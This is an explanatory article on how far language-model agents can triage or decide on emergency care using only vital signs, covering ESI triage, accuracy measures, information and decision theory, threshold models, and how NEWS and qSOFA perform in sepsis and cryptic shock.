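# Clinical decisions by language-model agents from vital signs without laboratory tests

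## Vital signs, laboratory tests and language-model triage

Vital signs are simple measurements of the body's basic functions. The five relevant here are heart rate, respiratory rate, oxygen saturation, blood pressure and temperature. A nurse can take all five at the bedside in a few minutes, and a wearable device can record some of them continuously. Laboratory tests take longer because they require drawing and analysing blood, but they show things that bedside readings don't.

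Large language models are programs that learn from huge amounts of text and write text in response to a prompt. Researchers have begun to give them patients' vital signs and ask how ill the patients are. Some of these systems receive no blood test or scan results. Whether anyone should rely on them depends on how often the missing results would have changed the answer. That varies with the illness and the decision being made.

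### What the five vital signs measure

Heart rate is the number of heartbeats per minute. StatPearls, an online medical reference, gives 60 to 100 as the normal adult range. The heart speeds up when the body needs more blood flow or when each beat delivers less blood, so the rate rises with exercise, fever, pain, fear, bleeding and dehydration.

Respiratory rate is the number of breaths per minute, normally about 12 to 20 in an adult. Breathing brings in oxygen and removes carbon dioxide, which makes blood more acidic when it builds up. People therefore breathe faster when their lungs take up too little oxygen or when acid builds up in the blood, whatever the cause. A rate of 24 breaths per minute could come from anxiety, pregnancy, pneumonia, a clot in the lungs or diabetic ketoacidosis (a build-up of acid in people who are short of insulin), all of which StatPearls lists as causes of fast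 breathing.

Oxygen saturation is the percentage of haemoglobin, the oxygen-carrying protein in red blood cells, that has oxygen attached. A pulse oximeter, usually a clip on the finger, estimates it by shining two wavelengths of light through the tissue. Healthy people have readings of about 96 to 100%, and clinicians treat anything below 90% as low. Because the figure is a percentage, a patient who has lost a third of their haemoglobin can still have a reading of 98%.

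Blood pressure is the force of the blood on the artery walls, measured in millimetres of mercury (mmHg). Systolic pressure, the higher number, is the peak as the heart contracts, and diastolic pressure, the lower number, is the level while it relaxes. Blood pressure is an imperfect stand-in for blood flow because the body can narrow its vessels and maintain pressure for a while even as the organs receive less blood.

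Temperature normally stays between about 36.5 and 37.5°C. Infection often raises it, though in severe infection it can also fall.

### What laboratory tests add

The blood tests below are common in emergency care. No vital sign can substitute for any of them, although a severe enough abnormality will usually change one or more vital signs eventually.

| Test | What it measures | What it can reveal |
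|---|---|---|
| Lactate | An acid that tissues release when they run short of oxygen | Failing circulation, sometimes before blood pressure drops |
| Troponin | A heart-muscle protein that leaks out of injured cells | Heart attack |
| Glucose and ketones | Blood sugar, and acids that the liver makes from fat | Low blood sugar; diabetic ketoacidosis |
| Potassium | A salt that governs the heart's electrical activity | Levels that can trigger a fatal heart rhythm |
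| Creatinine | A waste product of muscle that the kidneys clear | Kidney failure |
| Haemoglobin | The concentration of the oxygen-carrying protein | Anaemia and, after a delay, blood loss |
| White cells | The number of immune cells | Infection or inflammation |
| Blood gases | Oxygen, carbon dioxide and acidity of the blood | Failure to clear carbon dioxide; acid as the cause of fast breathing |

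Some diseases are defined partly by blood results, and sepsis is the main example. *The Central Role of the Inflammatory Response* reports the 2016 consensus definition of sepsis as life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by the body's disordered response to an infection. Doctors grade the dysfunction with the SOFA score (sequential organ failure assessment), several parts of which need blood results. *Biomarker combination and SOFA score for the prediction of mortality in sepsis* gives the criteria for septic shock, the most dangerous form, as a need for drugs to keep blood pressure up and a lactate above 2 mmol/L, despite adequate fluids. Without a lactate result, nobody can tell whether a patient meets these criteria.

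The older, less demanding definition, from 1992, required a known or suspected infection and abnormal results on at least two of temperature, heart rate, respiratory rate and white cell count. Three of these four are vital signs, so a clinician can often find two abnormal results before the laboratory reports. *Poor performance of quick-SOFA (qSOFA) score in predicting severe sepsis and mortality*, a study of patients admitted with infection from an emergency department, tested whether these criteria worked as well without the white cell count.

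### Indices that combine vital signs

Clinicians also combine vital signs into indices. Three of them recur in work on language models:

- Shock index = heart rate ÷ systolic pressure
- Mean arterial pressure = diastolic pressure + (systolic pressure − diastolic pressure) ÷ 3
- qSOFA ("quick SOFA") = one point each for a respiratory rate of 22 or more, a systolic pressure of 100 mmHg or less, and an altered mental state

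The shock index rises as heart rate increases and blood pressure falls, as usually happens in serious bleeding. In a healthy adult at rest it is roughly 0.5 to 0.7. Mean arterial pressure estimates the average pressure over a whole heartbeat. It is closer to the diastolic than the systolic pressure because the heart spends more of each beat relaxing than contracting. qSOFA is a bedside screen for patients with a suspected infection, and a score of two or more is positive.

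The Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023), a manual for triage nurses, describes a 28-year-old woman with pain across her abdomen whose last period was eight weeks ago. Her heart rate is 120, her respiratory rate 22, her blood pressure 92/50 and her temperature a normal 36.7°C. Her shock index is 120 ÷ 92, or 1.30, and her mean arterial pressure is 50 + 42 ÷ 3, or 64 mmHg. Her respiratory rate and blood pressure give her two qSOFA points before anyone checks whether she is confused.

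All three results are alarming, but none of them shows the cause. Based on her history, the handbook suggests internal bleeding from a ruptured ectopic pregnancy, one that has implanted outside the womb. Her qSOFA score is positive even though nothing points to an infection. An index like this makes a pattern in the readings easier to see but adds no information to them.

qSOFA has a further complication. Mental state is not one of the five vital signs, so a system that sees only those five can fill in two of the three items. If the numbers yield exactly one point, the patient may be positive or negative, and only someone who has talked to them can tell which.

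### Triage and the Emergency Severity Index

Triage means sorting patients by how soon they need care, while diagnosis means identifying what is wrong with them. A nurse can triage a patient correctly without a firm diagnosis. The 28-year-old's vital signs, for example, justify urgent care whether the cause is bleeding or something else. A patient can also have a clear diagnosis but no urgent need for care, such as a man with well-understood asthma who has lost his inhaler but feels fine.

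Most emergency departments in the United States (94%, by the figure that the Emergency Nurses Association cites) triage with the Emergency Severity Index, or ESI. It has five levels:

- Level 1: the patient needs an immediate lifesaving intervention, such as help with breathing.
- Level 2: the situation is high-risk, or the patient is newly confused or in severe pain or distress. Chest pain that suggests a heart attack belongs here if the patient is otherwise stable.
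- Level 3: the patient is stable and will probably need two or more types of resource.
- Level 4: the patient will probably need one.
- Level 5: the patient will probably need none.

"Resources" include laboratory tests, scans, intravenous fluids and specialist consultations. The nurse counts types of resource, so five blood tests count as one, while a blood test and a chest X-ray count as two. For levels 3 to 5, the nurse therefore has to predict whether the patient will need laboratory tests, but not what the results will be.

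The nurse checks the vital signs before assigning one of those three lower levels. For an adult, a heart rate above 100, a respiratory rate above 20 or an oxygen saturation below 92% is a reason to consider moving the patient up to level 2. Blood pressure and temperature have no adult cut-off at this step. The nurse can still use judgement. For example, one of the handbook's patients stays at level 3 with a heart rate of 102 because everything else is in range.

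Vital signs influence triage decisions in practice. Nejad and colleagues (2016), cited by the Emergency Nurses Association, studied 551 patients whom staff had moved from level 3 to level 2 and found that 97.8% had a raised heart rate or respiratory rate. The figure shows what prompted staff to move these patients, but not how many of them turned out to be seriously ill.

Triage normally comes before laboratory testing, so it is a natural task for a system that has no test results. One exception within ESI is profoundly low blood sugar, which puts a patient at level 1 but which no vital sign measures. A nurse detects it by testing a drop of blood with a bedside meter. Level 1 is still correct on arrival even if the patient recovers after a dose of sugar and goes home.

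### How studies measure accuracy

Sensitivity is the share of ill patients whom a test flags, and specificity is the share of well patients whom it does not flag. In *Diagnostic accuracy of quick SOFA score and inflammatory biomarkers*, a respiratory rate of 22 or more had a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 87.7% for bacteria in the blood, so it missed half of the patients who had them and falsely flagged about one in eight of those who did not. A lower cut-off would miss fewer patients but raise more false alarms.

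That trade-off depends on where one sets the cut-off. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises performance across all possible cut-offs. It is the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A score with an AUROC of 0.85 for death within a day ranks the patient who died as the sicker of the two in 85% of such pairs. The Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017) relies on this measure. NEWS is a British score that adds up points for the five vital signs, level of consciousness and use of extra oxygen. On nearly 200,000 sets of observations from one hospital, it beat 33 other scores at identifying patients who would have a cardiac arrest, go unexpectedly to intensive care or die within 24 hours. Even when the AUROC is high, a ward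 cannot work out from it how many patients the score will miss at the cut-off the ward uses.

If the correct triage level for the 28-year-old is 2, a system that answers 3 has under-triaged her, meaning it rated her as less urgent than she is, and one that answers 1 has over-triaged her. Lee, Shang and colleagues (2025) write in *Investigating LLMs in Clinical Triage* that over-triage wastes scarce resources in a crowded department, while under-triage endangers patients who cannot wait.

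All of these measures need a reference standard, the answer against which a study scores the system. It may be the level that a nurse assigned, a vote among clinicians, a final diagnosis or a later event such as death. The choice matters a good deal. Lee and colleagues tested language models on three collections of cases. With the same plain prompt, accuracy was 57% on hospital records, where the reference was the triage nurse's own decision; 52% on South Korean cases, which three experts had relabelled in hindsight; and 79% on teaching cases with clear-cut answers. Part of the gap arises because the teaching cases also had the fullest descriptions, but the last figure alone would overstate the models' accuracy.

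Nurses' decisions are an unreliable standard for judging a model. The Emergency Nurses Association cites studies in which nurses assigned the correct ESI level 59% of the time, and others that found under-triage of older patients and minority groups. A model that agrees perfectly with nurses' labels also reproduces their mistakes. Using later outcomes instead avoids this problem, but outcomes depend partly on how staff respond, a difficulty the Royal College of Physicians encountered when it developed NEWS. A prompt alarm that saves a patient's life looks like a false positive in the data because the patient survived.

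### Language-model agents and what they see

A language-model agent is a language model that works in several steps, calls tools such as code or record searches, and decides when to stop. A chatbot answering a single question is not an agent. An agent might compute a patient's shock index over the past two hours, find that it is rising, request a plot of blood pressure, and then give a triage level.

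Such an agent may lack laboratory results for several reasons. No results are available in the first minutes of an emergency visit. A person monitored by a device at home may not have had a blood test for months. Ambulance crews and clinics with little equipment may have no laboratory within reach. Partly for this reason, the Royal College of Physicians built NEWS from measurements that staff already took routinely, in and out of hospital. Sometimes the designers impose the limit. *A Multi-Agent Framework for Interpreting Multivariate Physiological Time Series* (Gabrielli, Velardi and colleagues, 2026) describes Vivaldi, an experimental emergency-department system that was instructed not to request laboratory tests.

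It helps to separate three input conditions:

- Vital signs only: the system sees the five measurements and at most the patient's age and sex.
- Triage information: it also sees the complaint, the history and the medicines, but no new test results.
- Full work-up: it has laboratory results as well, and usually imaging.

Another patient from the Emergency Nurses Association shows how history can change the interpretation of vital signs. She is 72, with a heart rate of 105, a respiratory rate of 24 and an oxygen saturation of 91% while breathing extra oxygen. These vital signs alone suggest a worsening lung problem. Her oxygen saturation is less alarming given her advanced chronic lung disease, because 90 to 91% is normal for her. But she has come in about an infected cat bite, and she takes inhaled steroids, which may blunt her body's response to infection. Sepsis is therefore a real possibility,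 and the handbook puts her at level 2. In a full work-up, lactate and white cell counts would help show how far any infection had gone.

Published descriptions often do not clearly distinguish the first two conditions. The instructions to Vivaldi's agents include the words "Only Vitals", yet Gabrielli and colleagues also supplied the patient's main complaint, past illnesses and current medicines. In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) had language models compare emergency patients by urgency using the complaint and medication history along with the vital signs. The Korean cases that Lee and colleagues used even contained a nurse's diagnosis. All three studies supplied triage information or more, so their good results are weak evidence of what a model could do with only five vital signs. For example, a complaint of chest pain can be enough to put a patient at ESI level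 2 even when every vital sign is normal.

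## What theory says about deciding with fewer measurements

Information theory and decision theory both apply to decisions made without blood tests. Information theory measures how much a set of readings reduces uncertainty about a disease, and decision theory is used to work out whether that reduction would change what anyone does. The results can differ because a test may be informative and still leave the patient's treatment the same.

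### Uncertainty and information

Let D be the state of a disease (present or absent), V the patient's vital signs and L the laboratory results. An event with probability p has a "surprisal" of −log₂ p, measured in bits. Heads on a fair coin has a surprisal of 1 bit, and an event with a one-in-eight chance has a surprisal of 3 bits. Entropy is the average surprisal, and it measures how uncertain D is before anyone examines the patient:

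- Entropy: H(D) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)
- Mutual information: I(D;V) = H(D) − H(D|V)
- Conditional mutual information: I(D;L|V) = H(D|V) − H(D|V,L)

Entropy is zero when the answer is certain and highest, at 1 bit, when p is 50%. H(D|V) is the average uncertainty that remains once the vital signs are known, and mutual information is the average uncertainty that the vital signs remove. Conditional mutual information is the average uncertainty that laboratory results would remove beyond that, so it is the information that a system without blood tests lacks.

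*A Review of the Application of Information Theory to Clinical Diagnostic Testing* (Benish, 2020) analyzes data on deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot that usually forms in the leg. Of 1,057 patients, 190 had a clot, so the initial uncertainty about the diagnosis, measured as entropy, was 0.680 bits. A clinical index based on history and examination reduced this by 0.111 bits on average. A blood test for D-dimer, a protein that often rises when there is a clot, reduced it by 0.125 bits. Together they reduced it by 0.197 bits, so the blood test added only 0.086 bits for a doctor who already had the index, because some of the information it provided was already available from the history and examination.

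Particular results can matter a lot, even though these averages look small. A patient with a low clinical index had a 4.5% chance of a clot, which fell to 0.9% with a negative D-dimer.

The number of bits a finding provides does not depend on how important the finding is. As Benish points out, learning that a patient with an even chance of survival has died provides one bit, the same as learning that a fair coin landed heads.

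### What computation cannot add

Suppose a program uses the vital signs to compute something else, W, such as a shock index, a graph or a written assessment. If W depends on the patient only through V, the data-processing inequality applies:

I(D;W) ≤ I(D;V)

A computation on the vital signs alone cannot provide more information about the disease than the vital signs themselves, and it can easily provide less. For example, a shock index (heart rate divided by systolic pressure) of 1.30 could come from a heart rate of 120 and a systolic pressure of 92, or from 156 and 120, and the index alone does not distinguish them. The same limit applies to an agent that computes dozens more statistics from the same signals.

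A language model's training does not remove the limit. General medical knowledge helps a model interpret a heart rate of 120, but it adds no new data about this patient. The model can get new data by looking up an old hospital record or asking the patient where it hurts.

In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) apply the inequality to teams of language models. If one agent has all the material and passes a summary to a second, the second cannot have more information about the right answer than the first. The lowest error rate achievable with the full material is also no higher than the lowest achievable with the summary. They prove this by noting that anyone with the full material could write the same summary and then follow the same rule as the second agent.

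They also compared single agents with teams on questions that need several steps of reasoning, giving both the same limit on reasoning text. The single agent was the best system, or statistically tied with the best, at every limit except the smallest.

The proof assumes a model that makes full use of its input. Real models can lose track of details in a long input, and Tran and Kiela accept that a team that filters the input could then do better. *PACE* (2026) adds that teams can also exceed the limit when a task needs separate contexts or outside tools running in parallel.

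A related objection, from Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, is that the classical theory of information assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. For example, the output of a good pseudorandom number generator follows entirely from a short starting key, yet it looks random to any realistic observer without the key. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a measure of information that accounts for the observer's limits, and under that measure computation can create information.

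Both points are compatible with the inequality. A model that is poor at division may well give better answers once a tool has calculated the shock index, because the tool helps it use information already in the readings. But no tool can recover a troponin level that the readings do not reflect.

### Why more data cannot hurt an ideal decision-maker

To compare decisions, one assigns a utility, a number for how good the result is, to each combination of action and disease state. Let U(V) be the highest average utility that anyone can achieve by choosing the best action for each set of vital signs, and let U(V,L) be the same with laboratory results included. Then:

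U(V,L) ≥ U(V)

Someone who has both vital signs and laboratory results can always ignore the laboratory results, so removing them cannot raise the best achievable utility.

This is the easy half of a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, calls one source of data more informative than another if, for any decision, every average loss achievable with the second is also achievable with the first. For problems with two possible states, he proved that this holds exactly when one could produce the second source from the first by adding noise or discarding part of it. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, removed an earlier restriction to experiments with a finite number of outcomes. The theorem covers vital signs alone because they can be produced from a full work-up by discarding the other results.

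A signal can carry more bits and still be less useful for a decision, so "more informative" here cannot be replaced with "more bits". *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017) constructs two signals about a situation with three possible states, one of which makes no difference to the decision. The signal with more bits mainly helps identify that state, and its best achievable utility is 3/8, against 1/2 for the other signal. In medicine, a test that distinguishes two viruses with the same treatment can provide a lot of information without helping the patient.

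Neither inequality shows that a given decision without blood tests will be worse. Both allow equality, which occurs in Blackwell's case when no laboratory result would change the best action. Both also concern averages, and a false positive can turn a correct decision about one patient into a wrong one. Blackwell's result assumes that the decision-maker weighs every result correctly and that getting the data has no downside. Blood tests take time, and a language model may handle extra data badly.

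### The threshold model

A missing result matters to the patient only if it could change their care. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer explain when a result could do that.

The simplest case has no test available. Let p be the probability of disease. B is how much better off an ill patient is with treatment than without it, and C is how much worse off a well patient is with treatment than without it. Treatment brings an average benefit of pB and an average harm of (1 − p)C. They balance at the treatment threshold:

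p = C ÷ (B + C) = 1 ÷ (1 + B/C)

If failing to treat an ill patient does 19 times as much harm as treating a well one, the threshold is 1 ÷ 20, or 5%. A doctor with these values would treat up to 20 people to reach one who is ill. *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* recommends finding the ratio through questions such as how many patients a doctor would send for biopsy to find one cancer. It also notes that sensitivity, specificity and AUROC cannot show whether using a test does more good than harm, because they leave out this ratio.

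A test adds a third option to treating and not treating. *Derivation of No Treat-Test and Test-Treat Probability Thresholds* (Kohn, 2009) compares the average loss from each option. Let Se and Sp be the test's sensitivity and specificity, and T its burden in money, delay or discomfort.

- Do not treat: pB
- Treat without testing: (1 − p)C
- Test, and treat if positive: p(1 − Se)B + (1 − p)(1 − Sp)C + T

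The test threshold is the probability of disease at which testing has the same expected loss as neither testing nor treating. Below it, a clinician would do neither. The test-treatment threshold is the probability at which testing has the same expected loss as treating without a test. Above it, it is better to treat without waiting for a result.

- Test threshold = [(1 − Sp)C + T] ÷ [(1 − Sp)C + Se × B]
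- Test-treatment threshold = [Sp × C − T] ÷ [Sp × C + (1 − Se)B]

For a blood test with 95% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and with B = 19, C = 1 and T = 0.08, the test threshold is 0.18 ÷ 18.15, or about 1%, and the test-treatment threshold is 0.82 ÷ 1.85, or about 44%. The test is worth doing only if the probability of disease is between these two thresholds.

Outside that range, the test result sometimes cannot change the treatment. If the probability starts below about 0.55%, even a positive result leaves it under the 5% treatment threshold. The decision is then determinable, meaning that it would be the same whatever the missing result was. Between 0.55% and 1%, a positive result would change the treatment, but positive results are too rare to justify the burden of testing.

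The thresholds also depend on how ill the patient is. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* observes that withholding treatment does more harm when the patient is severely ill, which lowers the treatment threshold. Abnormal vital signs can thus favour treatment by indicating both that the disease is more likely and that delay is more dangerous. The article also reports that there is no consensus on how to set the threshold and that clinicians weigh the risks differently.

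Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) report in *The threshold model revisited* that clinicians have made little use of the model because its thresholds often look implausibly far from the ones clinicians act on. The paper also identifies cases where the formula fails, such as when doctors diagnose a recurrent clot only after a new clot appears. The clot is then both the disease and the harm that treatment should prevent, so the calculation counts it twice. For such cases, Djulbegovic and colleagues treat the underlying condition as certain and compare the risk of the event with a different threshold, which is the harm of treatment divided by the fraction of events that treatment prevents. If treatment harms 2% of patients and prevents 80% of events, and the harm is as bad as the event, treatment is worthwhile when the risk of the event is above 2.5%. This version may suit early warning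 scores better, since they predict events such as cardiac arrest rather than diagnose a disease.

*Determinants of referral for suspected coronary artery disease* applies the model to general practitioners deciding whether to refer a patient, which is closer to what a triage system does than making decisions about drugs.

### A worked example

In this hypothetical example, 5% of 10,000 patients have a disease. Vital signs, classified as normal or abnormal, have a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 80%. The blood test described above has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 90%. The two are conditionally independent, meaning that among patients with the disease, the blood test is right equally often whether their vital signs are normal or abnormal, and the same is true among patients without it.

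| Vital signs | Blood test | Ill patients | Well patients | Probability of disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Not done | 200 | 7,600 | 2.6% |
| Normal | Negative | 10 | 6,840 | 0.15% |
| Normal | Positive | 190 | 760 | 20% |
| Abnormal | Not done | 300 | 1,900 | 13.6% |
| Abnormal | Negative | 15 | 1,710 | 0.87% |
| Abnormal | Positive | 285 | 190 | 60% |

If the test threshold is 1%, normal vital signs alone are not enough to send a patient home, because the chance of disease is still 2.6%, which is high enough to warrant the blood test. A negative result lowers that chance to 0.15%, so the patient can leave.

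Rather than treat everyone, a system without blood tests can recommend that someone else do the test. If no laboratory is within reach, the 5% treatment threshold applies instead, and a patient at 2.6% is better off without treatment. The same vital signs therefore justify different advice in a city hospital and a remote clinic.

The entropy before any measurement is 0.286 bits. *An information-oriented paradigm in evaluating accuracy and agreement in radiology* gives a formula for the mutual information of a yes-or-no test, where h(x) is the entropy of an event with probability x and Prev is the prevalence:

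I = h(Sp − (Se + Sp − 1) × Prev) + (h(Sp) − h(Se)) × Prev − h(Sp)

The vital signs alone reduce the uncertainty by about 0.026 bits, or 9%. The vital signs and blood test together reduce it by about 0.148 bits, or 52%. The difference, about 0.123 bits, is the conditional mutual information that a system loses without the blood test.

With the earlier values, and one unnecessary treatment counted as one unit of harm, treating nobody causes 500 × 19 = 9,500 units. Treating only the patients with abnormal vital signs causes 5,700 units, with 200 × 19 = 3,800 from missed patients and 1,900 from unnecessary treatments. Testing everyone and treating those who test positive causes 2,225 units, including 800 from the tests. Vital signs therefore provide just over half of the reduction in harm, although they supply only 17% of the combined information. This is partly because the prevalence happens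 to equal the treatment threshold, where even weak evidence can change the best action.

In this example, the vital signs no longer affect treatment once the blood result is available, because both groups with a positive result are above 5% and both groups with a negative result are below it. This is true even though the vital signs still provide nearly 0.02 bits of information that the blood test does not.

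The blood test also makes some individual decisions worse. Among patients with normal vital signs, 760 well people would be treated unnecessarily because of false positives, while 190 ill people would receive treatment they would otherwise have missed.

### Correlated errors

Real tests often violate the convenient assumption of conditional independence. For instance, an early infection might leave both the temperature and the white cell count normal. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains that when two tests tend to agree more often than they would by chance, the second is less sensitive among patients the first has missed.

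If the errors in the example coincide as much as the totals allow, all 25 ill patients with a negative blood test have normal vital signs, and all 950 well patients with a positive blood test have abnormal vital signs. The probability of disease after normal vital signs and a negative blood test is then 0.33% instead of 0.15%. This is still below 1%, so the decision to send these patients home doesn't change. After two abnormal results, the probability is 24% instead of 60%, so anyone who assumed independence would greatly overestimate the probability of disease in those patients.

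Correlation does not always reduce the total information. In this extreme case the two tests together provide 0.163 bits, slightly more than before, because no uncertainty remains when their results disagree. Benish also gives a hypothetical pair of tests that provide 0.281 and 0.083 bits separately but 0.424 bits together.

These correlations are hard to measure from hospital records because doctors order more blood tests for patients who look ill, which leaves the fewest results for people with normal vital signs. According to *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, accuracy estimates are generally biased when one test determines who gets the next and the analysis ignores this.

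### Repeated readings

A second set of vital signs is new data about the patient, so the data-processing inequality does not prevent it from helping. If each new set were conditionally independent of the last, two normal sets would reduce the probability of disease from 5% to 1.3%, and three would reduce it to 0.65%, which would be enough to send the patient home without a blood test.

The two sets of readings are unlikely to be fully independent, because whatever kept the first set normal may still be present an hour later. Suppose a second set is abnormal in only 20% of the ill patients whom the first set missed, and in 5% of the well patients whose first set was normal. Two normal sets then leave the probability of illness at 2.2%, barely lower than after one. If a disease does not affect vital signs at all, even frequent readings from a device would not help.

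Changes in vital signs over time carry some information. *Trends in the national early warning score are associated with subsequent mortality* reports this association in 11,331 ward patients at three centres, but notes that nearly all earlier research used a single set of values. Brekke, Puntervoll and colleagues (2019) write in *The value of vital sign trends in predicting and monitoring clinical deterioration* that changes before deterioration are well documented, but that it remains unclear how best to interpret them.

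The example also loses information by reducing the vital signs to normal or abnormal. In an illustration by Benish, a continuous measurement carries 0.106 bits of information, but only 0.071 bits when it is split at the best single cut-off. A system that uses the actual numbers should therefore do somewhat better than one given only whether each reading is in range.

### Clinics and emergency departments

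Normal vital signs in the example halve the odds of disease. How reassuring that is depends on where the odds start.

| Setting (illustrative) | Prevalence | Probability after normal vital signs | Probability after abnormal vital signs | Ill patients with normal vital signs, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | 1% | 0.5% | 2.9% | 40 |
| Worked example | 5% | 2.6% | 13.6% | 200 |
| Emergency department | 20% | 11.1% | 42.9% | 800 |

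In the clinic, normal vital signs justify sending a patient home, and the blood test could not have changed the treatment. Normal vital signs justify sending patients home at any prevalence below about 2%. In the emergency department, one in nine patients with the same readings has the disease. Even in the clinic, 40 ill patients per 10,000 would go home. *Implications of the impact of prevalence on test thresholds and outcomes* stresses that prevalence determines the absolute number of missed cases, whatever the accuracy of the test.

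The table uses fixed values for sensitivity and specificity, but both can vary with the patients. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* describes a review of 23 meta-analyses, one in three of which showed a significant link between prevalence and accuracy. Specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5% for each percentage point increase in prevalence. A rise in prevalence from 5% to 20% could therefore reduce the specificity of vital signs from 80% to as low as 72.5%, which would raise the probability of disease after normal readings from 11.1% to 12.1%.

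Differences between groups of patients can be larger. The same article cites an exercise test for coronary artery disease. A positive result multiplied the odds of disease by 17.0 in people with a systolic pressure of 100 to 140 mmHg, but by only 3.8 in people with a higher pressure.

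## Diseases that vital signs miss, and errors in the measurements

The worked example assumed that abnormal vital signs would flag 60% of ill patients and 20% of well ones. Goodacre, Sutton and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of the National Early Warning Score version 2 (NEWS2)*, tested the current version of NEWS on 3,990 adults at an emergency department in Sheffield, England. Specialists in emergency medicine reviewed hospital records and judged that 164 of the patients had needed time-critical treatment, such as emergency surgery or antibiotics for sepsis. A score above 4, at which the department's software prompts an urgent response, flagged 51.8% of those patients (the sensitivity) and 6.4% of the others (a specificity of 93.6%).

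A score of 4 or less lowered the chance of needing such treatment from 4.1% to 2.2%, roughly halving the odds, as normal vital signs did in the worked example. NEWS2 also counts level of consciousness and use of extra oxygen, so a system given only the five vital signs has less information than the score uses.

The score missed 79 patients, and its miss rate depended heavily on the condition. It missed 18 of the 21 who needed emergency surgery, but only 14 of the 66 who needed antibiotics for an infection that had caused shock or organ failure. Some of the misses would do little harm in practice. For example, nine patients with open fractures scored 4 or less, but anyone who saw the leg or heard the complaint would have known they needed treatment.

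### Sepsis

In sepsis, inflammation widens the blood vessels and makes them leak. A faster heartbeat often keeps blood pressure up for hours, and breathing speeds up as acid accumulates. Meanwhile the kidneys, liver or clotting system may be failing, which only blood tests show.

qSOFA, the three-item bedside screen, misses many of these patients. Tong and Deng (2026), in *Sepsis screening tools in resource-limited settings*, pooled 27 studies of 30,310 adults in low- and middle-income countries. In the 22 studies that tested qSOFA, its sensitivity was 51% and its specificity 83%. The results varied widely, and one study of 760 emergency patients in Pakistan reported a sensitivity of 96% for severe sepsis. Some of the variation probably comes from the reference standard, since Tong and Deng accepted formal sepsis criteria, a clinician's diagnosis or death in hospital.

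NEWS catches more cases of sepsis than qSOFA but raises more false alarms. *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) Outperforms Quick Sepsis-Related Organ Failure (qSOFA) Score* covers 556 patients with a suspected infection whom ambulances brought to a hospital in Lausanne, Switzerland. Of these, 300 had sepsis. A NEWS of 5 or more had a sensitivity of 86% and a specificity of 55%, compared with 34% and 90% for qSOFA. The comparison excludes another 330 patients because staff had not recorded all their vital signs.

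Much of the difference between NEWS and qSOFA comes from their cut-offs. *National Early Warning Score Does Not Accurately Predict Mortality*, a meta-analysis of patients with infections outside intensive care, reports an AUROC of 0.70 for both scores in predicting death. At the usual cut-offs, NEWS had a sensitivity of 71% and a specificity of 60%, while qSOFA had 48% and 80%. Switching from qSOFA to NEWS therefore mostly means that a hospital misses fewer patients but has more false alarms.

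The sepsis figures may also overstate how well both scores identify sepsis. The SOFA criteria give points for low blood pressure, poor oxygenation and reduced consciousness as well as for abnormal blood results. The findings that raise a patient's NEWS can therefore also help that patient meet the criteria for sepsis.

Ambulance crews have a harder time identifying sepsis because most of their patients have no infection. *Sepsis incidence, suspicion, prediction and mortality in emergency medical services* (Piedmont, Goldhahn and colleagues, 2024) linked German ambulance records to hospital diagnoses. For sepsis, NEWS2 had a sensitivity of 73.1% and a specificity of 81.6%, while qSOFA had a sensitivity of 23.1% and a specificity of 96.6%. Only about one in 15 patients with a positive NEWS2 had sepsis.

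The Surviving Sepsis Campaign (2026), an international group that writes sepsis guidelines, describes the study by Piedmont and colleagues as a comparison of 221,429 records, but that is the number of insurance claims in the study. The accuracy figures come from 4,503 adults, of whom 78 had sepsis. Piedmont and colleagues give a confidence interval of 71.8 to 74.4% for the sensitivity of NEWS2, which is the interval one gets by counting all 4,503 adults as septic. Calculated from the 78 who had sepsis, the interval is about 62 to 82%.

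Many measurements were also missing. Crews had recorded every item the scores needed in only 8.2% of 110,419 cases, temperature in 17.8% and respiratory rate in 27.9%, so the researchers had to fill in many values. The 1992 SIRS criteria include the white cell count. Without it, their sensitivity was only 28.2%, compared with Tong and Deng's pooled figure of 86%. The patients also differed, so the missing blood test explains only part of the gap.

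The Surviving Sepsis Campaign recommends NEWS, NEWS2, SIRS or MEWS (the Modified Early Warning Score) over qSOFA as a single screening tool. It also cites a trial of 60,055 patients in which fewer died after hospitals introduced qSOFA alerts with staff education and feedback, so a score with low sensitivity can still be useful as part of a wider programme.

### Shock with normal blood pressure

In shock, the tissues receive too little blood. The body can narrow vessels in the skin, gut and kidneys to keep blood pressure normal until its reserves run out, even while lactate is rising. Doctors call the combination of normal pressure and high lactate "cryptic shock".

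*Outcomes of patients undergoing early sepsis resuscitation for cryptic shock* (Puskarich, Trzeciak and colleagues, 2011) compared 53 septic patients who had normal blood pressure and a lactate of at least 4 mmol/L with 247 whose blood pressure stayed low after fluids. About one in five patients in each group died in hospital (11 of 53 and 48 of 247). The groups are small, so the true difference in mortality could be 10 percentage points or more in either direction. All the patients received intensive early treatment, but a system given normal blood pressure readings and no lactate result might not have recommended it for the first group.

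Cryptic shock, in which lactate is high but blood pressure does not stay low, is fairly common in sepsis. *Stratifying septic patients using lactate* describes 1,948 patients in ten Brazilian hospitals. Of the 381 with a lactate above 4 mmol/L, 162 did not have persistently low blood pressure. As a test for high lactate, persistently low blood pressure had a sensitivity of 57% and a specificity of 65%. Many patients with cryptic shock have a fast heart rate or fast breathing, so a system that uses all five vital signs should do better than one that relies on blood pressure alone.

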